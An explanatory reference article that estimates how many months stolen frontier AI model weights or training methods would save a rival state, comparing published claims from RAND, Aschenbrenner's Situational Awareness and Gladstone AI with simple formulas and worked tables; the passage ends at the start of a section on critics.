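# How many months stolen frontier AI model weights would save a rival state: the published estimates

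## What it means to say that stolen weights save months

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic starts with a network of adjustable numbers and runs an enormous body of text through it on thousands of chips, while an automatic procedure corrects the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The final numbers are saved in a file. Since 2023, security and strategy analysts have warned that a rival state could steal such a file from a leading American company and reach the frontier of the technology sooner. A few estimate the gain in months, while others write of a lost lead or erased years without explaining what they are counting.

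*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) as the product of heavy spending on computing power, data and algorithms. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights has to assemble all of those inputs again. According to RAND, someone with a copy needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which a thief might work out from the file itself. RAND priced that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

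Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show that a copy of a model works without its developer's involvement. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the developer's own score on a science benchmark. A thief would have the weights but not the recommended settings, which is one reason to allow for some delay between the theft and useful work.

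How many chips a thief needs depends on the use. A small team of hackers can run a model on a few servers, but supplying a whole economy takes data centres. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire points out that DeepSeek admitted it could not serve V4 Pro to most of its customers for lack of chips. DeepSeek already owned the weights, so a thief with the same chips would hit the same limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which training costs stay flat while the computing needed to run a model grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use the model at its owner's scale would then still have to pay most of the owner's total costs.

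The rival in this literature is nearly always China. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose data run to the end of 2025, and China is the only country close behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 (2026) leaves out other countries for the same reason, writing that the United States and China have the best models, most of the research and most of the chips, and that Europe has shown no serious interest in competing. Other states could also steal and run a model, but "months saved" means little for a country that was never going to build one.

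All the estimates are projections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time (it cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024). Neither leak shows how much time a state would gain by stealing a closed model.

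### The basic sum

Three quantities need separate names. The lead is the number of calendar months between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it without theft. Months saved is how much earlier the rival can use the capability because it stole the weights. The remaining gap is how many months the rival still trails once the stolen model is in use. The months saved follow from a subtraction:

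months saved = L − x − y, and never below zero

L is the lead for one model, measured as the months the rival would need, from the day the developer completes it, to build an equal by itself. The time from completion to theft is x, and the time from theft to useful operation is y. The formula is original to this reference and is meant for comparing published claims.

A rival that trails by six months (L = 6) might copy the weights one month after the developer completes the model (x = 1) and need another month to get the copy working (y = 1). The theft would then save 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 months and leave a gap of two months. If the rival instead copied the weights after five months and needed two more to get them working, the result would be 6 − 5 − 2 = −1. The saving would be zero, because the rival would have finished its own equivalent model a month before the stolen copy worked.

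The saving can therefore never exceed L, so a theft cannot save years when the lead is only months. If the theft saves any time at all, the remaining gap is x + y, whatever the size of L. So anyone who says theft would wipe out the whole lead is claiming either that both delays are close to zero or that the thief can take the model before the developer has finished it.

L is the lag without stolen weights, but the rival may have had other help, so "unaided" is slightly inaccurate. The White House and the leading American labs say Chinese developers already train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation that doesn't require access to the weights. US officials have also said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips. Any help from these sources is already reflected in the lag that analysts observe, so a theft adds only what the rival could not get by other routes.

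### Three claims that often travel together

The formula covers only one benefit of theft, which is that the rival gets today's model sooner. Writers on theft often add two more, that the stolen model speeds up the rival's research and that it helps the rival build the next model sooner. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, includes all three: Beijing could use the stolen systems for military and cyber work, speed up its AI research and reach long-term parity, and have its developers use the models to create next-generation ones. Each claim might be true, but they need different evidence, and an estimate for one may not apply to the others.

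Suppose, as in the example above, that the leader finishes Model A in January. The rival would match it in July, but steals it in February and has it running in March, which gives it access four months sooner. In July the leader finishes Model B, which the rival, still six months behind, would match the following January. To match Model B, the rival needs chips to train on, suitable data and a working method. Stealing Model A doesn't give it chips. If the theft also provides no usable know-how and no help with the research, the rival still matches Model B in January. The theft has then saved four months on Model A and none on Model B, and the lead, which shrank to two months in March, is back to six by July.

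Whether the result is really zero depends on how much the rival can learn from the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on licensing frontier AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is about right for running the model but too strong for building its successor, because the developers who trained the model also know how they did it. RAND researchers use the term "algorithmic insights" for this kind of knowledge, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, as distinct from the finished weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, which is probably a fair description, though the paper does not commit to how many.

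Conversely, a spy who steals a training method without any weights gives the rival no model to run immediately, but may well bring forward its next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. For a state short of chips, a better training method could be worth more than a copy of a model that will be out of date within a year.

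Under the research claim, access to a stolen model could help the rival build the next one sooner. If its engineers use Model A from March to write code and run experiments, they may build their own equivalent of Model B before January. How much sooner depends on the research multiplier (how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it) and on whether the rival is short of ideas or of chips. However, in an analysis of how labs with little computing power compete, Epoch AI argues that using a rival's models or copying its innovations mainly helps a lab catch up, and that only better algorithms and data of its own give it a chance of passing the frontier.

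*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that adversaries who steal weights erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but it does not define the advantage, so readers cannot tell what the years measure. If the phrase refers to access to today's model, it cannot be right if the lead is under a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lead at up to nine months in November 2026. The phrase could still be right about a future lead, since McGuire thinks that stricter export controls would open one "measured in years, not months". It could also refer to research effort rather than calendar time.

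### Why the lead has no single value

Analysts have to estimate L, and reasonable methods give very different answers for the same model.

Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models is hard partly because models come out at intervals. For each date, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, then drops when a new Chinese model comes out. From 2023 to the end of 2025 it ranged from 4 to 14 months, with a mean of 7. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old.

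The choice of tests matters at least as much. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, some of them not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, but this is harder to do with private ones. CAISI also chose its tests in advance instead of picking them by their results, so its figure deserves more weight, though it still reflects one agency's selection.

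The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding that one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models over the first five months of 2026. This is a different comparison from China against the United States, but it has the same problem. The average lag was four months if an open model counted as level whenever the closed one was not significantly better, and six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Over the same period, the open models trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities. Epoch later estimated that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points would be about seven months of progress. That third answer, from much the same data, is a calculation from Epoch's figures and not an Epoch finding.

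Some published gaps are not measured in months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead. That lead is a difference in scores, and converting it to months requires knowing how fast scores rise on that measure.

Just after the Chinese model Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July 2026, scaling01 measured its lag behind American models in several ways. One way is to find the nearest American models above and below it. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Another is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This reduces the effect of when individual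 models happened to be released, but it can hide a real break in the trend. Both methods look backward, giving the time since the frontier was at the rival's current level. A forward-looking measure gives the time the rival will need to reach today's frontier.

| Index | How scaling01 reads the gap | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
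| Epoch index | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch index | Forward, until the Chinese trend reaches Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. The Epoch score for Kimi K3 was scaling01's own preliminary calculation, and the score for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was converted from a different scale. The two indexes also measure different things. The Artificial Analysis index leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 regards it as more a guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability.

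The months-saved formula should in principle use the forward-looking gap, because L is the wait for a model that the rival does not yet have. That gap is also the least certain because it is a forecast, and scaling01's 11-month estimate has a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Nearly all published leads are backward-looking. They also start at public release, whereas L starts at completion, which can be weeks earlier. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

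With x and y at one month each, as in the first example, the theft saves no time if the lead is 1.5 months, about four months if it is 6.1, and nine months if it is 11.

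## RAND since 2023: why stolen weights matter, without a figure in months

RAND's research on AI theft is mostly about how to prevent it. The reports cover attackers and defences in detail but barely cover how much time a thief would gain. An interim report on model weights in 2023 grew into *Securing AI Model Weights* in May 2024. A third report, from July 2026, applied the same method to algorithmic insights. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, co-wrote all three.

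### Why RAND put the weights first

In 2023 Nevo and his co-authors were already making the cost argument that the 2024 report repeats. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports their view that someone who acquired the weights could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. That saving doesn't convert directly into months, because a rival with a large budget may be short of chips or know-how rather than cash.

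Nevo told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that within two years AI models would matter greatly for national security, for instance because someone could misuse them to develop biological weapons. He was predicting when models would become dangerous, not how much sooner a thief would have one.

In the same article, William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, argued that it was already too late to control weights because open-source developers were catching up very quickly. If he was right, L is small and a stolen model soon goes out of date. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, agreed only that the open models available then did not pose the risks that worried him most. The two positions are compatible, because a stolen model might put a state only a few months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and those months could still be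 dangerous.

The 2024 report also argued that weights are easier to defend than a developer's other assets. RAND pointed out that the files are huge, running to terabytes for a frontier model, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Most people who work with a model can do so through a restricted interface that doesn't let them read the full weights. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a network's architecture, and many more employees need to know it. Developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from dealers, so they do not fully control it. Part of the case for protecting weights first is therefore that protection has a good chance of working, regardless of how much time a theft would save.

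The other part is misuse. A thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions. This harm does not depend on a lead either, since a criminal group could also cause it.

RAND did not estimate how much time a theft would save, either in these arguments or in the chapters on method and attackers. The report has nonetheless become a standard reference. Another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), cites a review that lists the earlier report among the standards behind the security policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Those companies can draw on it for a description of threats and defences.

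Nevo addressed the question more directly in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked him whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them. He replied that it depends on what the attacker wants them for and what the defender is worried about. That seems right, because an intelligence service that wants help with one hacking operation may be satisfied with a six-month-old model, while a state that wants to lead in AI has to keep up with every new release.

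### The security levels

RAND's best-known contribution is a scale of five security levels. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defines by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What the attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
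| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, but only that an SL5 system, at the top of the scale, "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attacks of its own class. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year.

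The durations in the table are the time that attackers spend working. They don't estimate x, the time from a model's completion to its theft, because the work can start before the model exists. An agency that has spent two years getting into a company's systems could copy a new model within days of its completion.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The scores therefore do not measure the chance of a complete theft or what a state would gain from one.

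Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft of weights by a state is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. If one has, the lag that analysts measure between Chinese and American models already includes its effect, and L, which excludes theft, is longer than that measured lag.

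### "Years of AI progress"

The closest phrase to an estimate is in the summary of the 2026 report, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft or leakage of algorithmic insights "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". In the second chapter, they explain that they do not attempt to "assess or quantify the impact of the theft of particular insights". They add that some forecasting studies have tried to, and cite the security forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025.

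The two passages are consistent only if the first is read as a description of the stakes, not as a finding. No calculation supports the word "years", which also has a different meaning elsewhere in the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the spread of insights could erase advantages "that took years and billions of dollars to establish", and repeat the point in their conclusion. Here the years are the time the leader spent on the work. A company can spend three years on research and be only six months ahead, because its rivals were also working during that time. The wording on their web page, that disclosure "could erode technological leads", is milder still.

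The study could not have produced a number of years, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about the feasibility of attacks, not about time saved. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by submitting their answers separately. They rated how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker, and how well various defences would work. The discussions covered what counts as an algorithmic insight, who is capable of stealing one, and which measures reduce the risk. The researchers then interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, compared the rated strength of attackers with that of defences, and adjusted their security levels where the two did not match.

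The group was also not chosen to estimate how much time a theft would save. The list of participants includes four security engineers, four heads of security, three specialists in human spying and three in hardware, but only one person listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The group is well suited to judging whether an attack would work, but judging how much sooner a stolen training method would give a Chinese company its next model takes experience of building models. The researchers sorted their notes using a label for remarks on the time and cost of obtaining or discovering an insight, but their chapters of findings contain no estimate based on it.

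The lack of a figure in months mattered in the experts' own debate about the strictest levels of protection, under which researchers would work in isolated buildings, give up remote work and most travel, and possibly live on site. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts generally disputed neither the need for such measures nor their high cost. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost, which depends on how much the insights are worth. Mitch and colleagues raise a similar problem for governments: strict security rules could slow even rich developers and give foreign competitors, such as those in China, an advantage. If the lead is all that matters, a policy that delays an American company by three months to prevent a theft that would save a rival one month does more harm than good. Determining whether a given policy does so requires estimates of both the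 delay and the time a theft would save.

### A model to use, or a method to reuse

RAND's most useful contribution to the question of time is its distinction between a stolen model and a stolen method. A state can use a stolen model at once, but it can apply a stolen method to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "a generative advantage" and conclude that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model, because they give "the capacity to build frontier AI".

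Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's preferences between a model's answers to train it further. A state that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on more useful.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that a stolen training recipe is worth little to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief could still sell it to someone who has them. In the months-saved formula, y is much longer for insights than for weights, because the rival has to train a new model before it benefits. But the benefit of stolen insights does not end when the leader releases its next model.

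Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for the time an insight stays valuable to its owner. They say it can be cut short if a better technique replaces the insight or another developer discovers it independently. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

Insights are also much harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers. They are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and an employee can give away an important one in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate set of five security levels for insights, and suggest a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

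Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as evidence that good algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware. These models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with, they write, an order of magnitude less computing power and money. The budget comparison is weak. A footnote in the same report explains that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research, and that outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The example also concerns what better methods can do for a company that has them, not how much stealing them would save.

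### What the years could be

It is possible to give "years of AI progress" a definite meaning using a rate from the report itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the improvement in algorithms at roughly threefold a year, so that a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance a year later. Suppose a stolen insight lets the rival reach a given performance with k times less computing power than before. Ordinary progress multiplies efficiency by 3 in one year, by 9 in two, and by 3 to the power t in t years. Setting that equal to k and solving for t gives

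years of algorithmic progress = ln k / ln 3

where ln is the natural logarithm. A twofold gain is worth about 0.6 years, or between seven and eight months. A tenfold gain is worth about 2.1 years. This is arithmetic from RAND's rate and not an estimate by RAND, which does not say how large a gain a typical theft would bring.

"Years" in the plural therefore requires at least a ninefold gain over what the rival already knows. One insight might provide that. A thief could also combine smaller ones, since independent gains multiply, and two threefold improvements would make a ninefold one. But a single trick that cut training costs by a third would save only about four and a half months.

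Two years of algorithmic progress might also save the rival less than two years, because the rival trains each new model with more computing power as well as better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold gain from algorithms, this makes effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grow about fifteenfold a year. At this pace, a rival would reach a tenfold improvement without any theft in ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months.

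If the rival's own training compute grows c-fold each year, the theft saves it at most ln k / ln(3c) years. The table, also calculated from the report's rates, gives this maximum in months for a rival whose training compute stays flat (c = 1) and for one that matches the growth at the frontier (c = 5).

| Gain from the stolen insight | Months, computing power flat | Months, computing power growing fivefold a year |
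|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 times | 12 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 25 | 10 |
| 100 times | 50 | 20 |

China's developers probably fall between the two columns, because export controls restrict their supply of chips but don't stop it. The same stolen insight saves more months for a rival that can add fewer chips each year, because that rival has fewer other ways to improve.

These figures are all upper limits. They assume that the insight works as well on the rival's chips as on the owner's, and they leave out the time needed to implement it and train a model with it. They also leave out the possibility that the rival would soon have found the insight itself. If its own researchers would have found a tenfold improvement six months later, stealing it saves at most six months. The threefold annual rate is rounded and rests on data that end in 2023. A halving every eight months is a factor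 of 2.8 a year, which would make the tenfold gain worth 2.2 years instead of 2.1.

This conversion works for insights because they change how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power in every later training run. It does not carry over to stolen weights, because a copy of Model A has no such effect on the training of Model B, apart from any know-how or research help it provides.

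Someone could still try to apply the formula to weights by comparing the effective compute behind the stolen model with that behind the rival's best model. If the ratio were ten and the rival's effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, the rival would need about ten months to match the stolen model by itself. But those ten months are another estimate of L, so the two delays must still be subtracted. If each delay were one month, the theft would save about eight months on the stolen model.

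## June 2024: the case for locking down the labs, and the claim that the whole lead would vanish

Days after RAND published its 2024 report on model weights, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder claim about what a theft could do. It appears in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph he published himself in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work) by about 2027, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them, by the end of the decade.

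Aschenbrenner expected American training methods to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Separately, he warned that China might steal the weights of a future model that can do AI research by itself, in which case "any lead the US had would vanish".

### The lead he assumes

Aschenbrenner never measures the American lead. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects American labs to be "years ahead" by default, provided they keep their methods secret. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on competition with China, he argues that the United States needs a healthy lead of "say 2 years". His main evidence about the gap in 2024, given in a footnote, is that the Chinese model Yi-Large reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it.

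He expected the gap to widen because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. The data so far do not show it widening, and Epoch AI's mean gap of seven months suggests the lead at risk may be much smaller than he assumed.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, he responds to people who think the United States would stay ahead even if its secrets or weights leaked. Perhaps it would, he writes, but a lead of one to two years is very different from a lead of one to two months. This is the closest he comes to comparing the lead before and after a theft. If theft cut the longer lead to the shorter one, it would save China between 10 months (12 − 2) and 23 months (24 − 1). That range is arithmetic on his round numbers, and he does not offer it as an estimate.

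He cares about the difference mainly because of safety. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months (his example) to check that its systems are under control. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave it four months behind.

### Secrets that leak within two years

The "12-24 months" in the essay is the period in which Aschenbrenner expected the leak to happen, from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Readers can easily mistake it for the time a theft would save, especially in a short quotation such as the one in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He measures the value of the secrets in computing power. He writes that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and that the American advantage in methods could reach 10 to 100 times within a few years.

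The formula from the previous section converts these multiples into time. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, puts the trend in algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, close to RAND's threefold. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes two years and a hundredfold gain takes four. Aschenbrenner also thinks that training compute has been growing about as fast as algorithms have been improving. A rival that kept up with that growth could make up the difference without theft in half the time, so theft would save it at most one year for a tenfold gain and two for a hundredfold gain. His "healthy lead" of two years is therefore about what a hundredfold advantage in methods would give.

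The multiples are the weak part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because he doesn't derive them from any particular secret and they depend on China failing to find the same methods by itself. He expected the next breakthroughs to involve reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and artificially generated data, and thought China would be stuck without them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the American firm Gladstone AI, cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as clear evidence that China has made significant independent progress on algorithms. Harris and Harris also believe that China has penetrated all the leading American labs, so they have no obvious motive to play down theft.

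Aschenbrenner supports secrecy with the example of the German atomic bomb project. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists made an error in their own measurements, had nothing to check them against, and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their project. The example shows that withholding one result can set a rival back a long way. But thousands of people in universities and companies work on AI, compared with the few physicists who worked on chain reactions in 1940, so someone else is more likely to find a withheld result or correct a mistaken one.

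### Theft on the eve of automated research

Aschenbrenner thought the weights of 2024 were worth little to a rival. He writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that stealing GPT-4 without the method behind it "doesn't do that much for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He argues that China could then start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. The AI 2027 scenario later attached dates and numbers to such a theft.

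The argument needs four premises:

1. AI models can do the work of AI researchers, and running many copies would make progress much faster.
2. China has enough chips to run those copies in large numbers.
3. China steals the weights just before the acceleration starts.
4. China can go on improving the model without help from its developer.

Aschenbrenner puts most of his effort into arguing that AI can automate research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He accepts that this would not make research a million times faster, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. He settles on a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he supports it by arguing that automated researchers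 would make fewer mistakes and choose their experiments better.

Aschenbrenner reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who points out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that academics often work on the wrong problems, do not know what the labs know, and cannot work at ten times human speed. His reply may be right about an American lab with a huge supply of chips. It is less convincing for a thief with few chips, whose excellent researchers, much like Bradbury's academics, would have little computing power for experiments.

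*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that China can make adequate chips at somewhat higher cost and can build power stations faster than the United States.

In a footnote, he defends the claim that China could continue alone against people who say that stolen secrets are useless without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody writes down. He agrees that running a very large training job takes such skill, but says that Chinese companies already train large models and have it. The rest, he says, is a recipe that an insider could pass on in an hour-long call. This was a reasonable view in 2024, and DeepSeek's record since then supports the part about engineering skill. It is harder to know from outside whether the recipe is that short.

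### From some months to the whole lead

The example from the first section can show what each premise contributes. The leader finished Model A in January, and the rival had a stolen copy running in March, four months before it could have built its own. Model A was an ordinary model, so the theft saved the rival no time on Model B.

Now suppose that Model A is an automated researcher, and that running it takes either country from there to superintelligence in 12 months. The leader gets there the following January. Without the theft the rival would start in July and finish the July after. With the theft it starts in March and finishes the following March, two months after the leader. The four months are saved on superintelligence as well as on Model A, because the rival stole the means of making the next system. **Automated research is therefore the premise that turns a saving on one model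 into a lasting reduction of the lead.**

The table shows what happens to the rival's position on the next system if one premise fails and the others hold. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Aschenbrenner.

| Case | Months behind without theft | Months behind with theft | Months saved on the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The model does not speed up research | 6 | 6 | 0 |
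| The rival's chips allow only half the leader's pace | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| The theft comes four months after completion instead of one | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The rival cannot improve the model until it has built its own | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the second and last rows, the rival still gets to use Model A four months early, which could matter a great deal for hacking or weapons research. Stealing a model that can do research does not erase a lead if the leader can run it much faster. In the row on chips, the theft also saves four months, but the rival needs 24 months for what takes the leader 12, so it ends up 14 months behind, further than when it started.

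Even if all four premises hold, the lead shrinks to two months rather than vanishing. As in the basic sum, the time between completion and useful operation remains as a gap. *Lock Down the Labs* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China already downloads all American AI research and code every night. If that were true of weights too, the theft would come within a day of completion, and only the time to get the model working would remain. Aschenbrenner's claim that the rival could have been "way behind" before is better supported, because the remaining gap does not depend on the original lead. A rival that had trailed by 24 months would also end up two months behind, saving 22 months.

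A two-month delay would also matter more than it does now. At ten times the ordinary pace, the leader would make 20 months' worth of ordinary progress while the rival stole the model and set it up. The rival would then be further behind in capability than before the acceleration, when it trailed by six months' worth. To avoid this, it would have to get the stolen model working within about 18 days of the model's completion. Without the theft, the rival would be much worse off, because the leader would make five years' worth of progress before the rival could begin.

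### If the acceleration is gradual

Aschenbrenner's more cautious schedule has no single moment at which theft becomes decisive, though "the eve" suggests one. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he allows that the last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. In that case AI would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by more than 3 times the following year, and by 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029.

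The value of a theft depends heavily on the stage at which it happens. As a rough estimate, if a theft gives the rival a model four months early, and the model makes its research m times faster, the rival gains 4 × (m − 1) months of ordinary progress. This is two months at a multiplier of 1.5, four at 2, eight at 3 and 36 at 10. The estimate assumes that the rival has no AI help of its own, so it overstates the gain for a country with good models. On this schedule, stealing an early research assistant would help a rival about as much as a modest improvement in its methods, and the claim that the whole lead would vanish applies only to the last stage.

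A gradual acceleration gives defenders more warning, but it also lets a spy who missed one model try to steal the next.

### What a lockdown would cost

Aschenbrenner's proposed measures include data centres cut off from outside networks, research in secure government-style facilities, and strict vetting of staff. He responds in *Lock Down the Labs* to the complaint that this would slow American labs down, arguing that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown still keeps 90% of its speed as a national advantage, but would lose all of that advantage if China stole its work immediately.

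A 10% slowdown loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, so it is justified only if the theft it prevents would save China more time than that. His comparison with a lead of zero also assumes that China steals everything instantly and can use all of it, which is the point in dispute.

The time needed to build the defences is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching RAND's SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Aschenbrenner foresees that an unprepared country would have to either press ahead with weak security or wait and risk losing its lead. A country with a seven-month lead would lose more by waiting 18 months than it could from any theft. This supports his demand that the work start early but weakens the case for stopping research until the work is done.

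### "There is no lead for us to lose"

Jeremie and Edouard Harris published their Gladstone AI report in April 2025, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists in AI, intelligence, special operations and related fields. They go further than Aschenbrenner, writing that until the United States has secured its labs, "there is no lead for us to lose". Their executive summary and strategy chapter give no estimate of how many months a theft would save.

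The sentence reads like a claim that China has already caught up, which the measured gap contradicts. Part of the argument is that American agencies cannot legally spy on American companies while Chinese agencies can, so a breakthrough in San Francisco may reach the Chinese military before it reaches the Pentagon. That could be true even if Chinese companies were a year behind American ones, but this lead between governments is different from the one most estimates in this literature describe.

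They also repeat a claim from anonymous lab insiders that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* later found no confirmed public case. If the insiders are right, the thefts did not bring Chinese models level with American ones, since the public gap never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025. One explanation may be that a state kept the stolen models for secret use, which public tests would not detect. Another, suggested by Aschenbrenner's remark about GPT-4, is that weights of that generation did little for a rival's own research.

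Harris and Harris's main scenario includes sabotage, which Aschenbrenner's does not. When an American lab comes close to superintelligence, China steals what it needs, secretly sabotages the lab's further work, and hands the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. According to Harris and Harris, some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, consider this the most likely outcome on the present course.

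Sabotage matters here because theft alone can at best bring a rival level with the leader. To get ahead, the rival must then move faster or slow the leader down. The security lead at one data centre told the researchers that recovering from one kind of cheap attack would take at least six months and perhaps a year. If the rival trails by two months after its theft and then stops the leader for six, it ends up four months ahead. This calculation assumes that the leader has no other data centre where it can continue, and the resulting lead comes more from the sabotage than from the theft.

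Harris and Harris mention a related framework that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, helped to develop. He set it out in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. The argument depends on whether rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects, not on how many months a stolen model would save.

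### The critics

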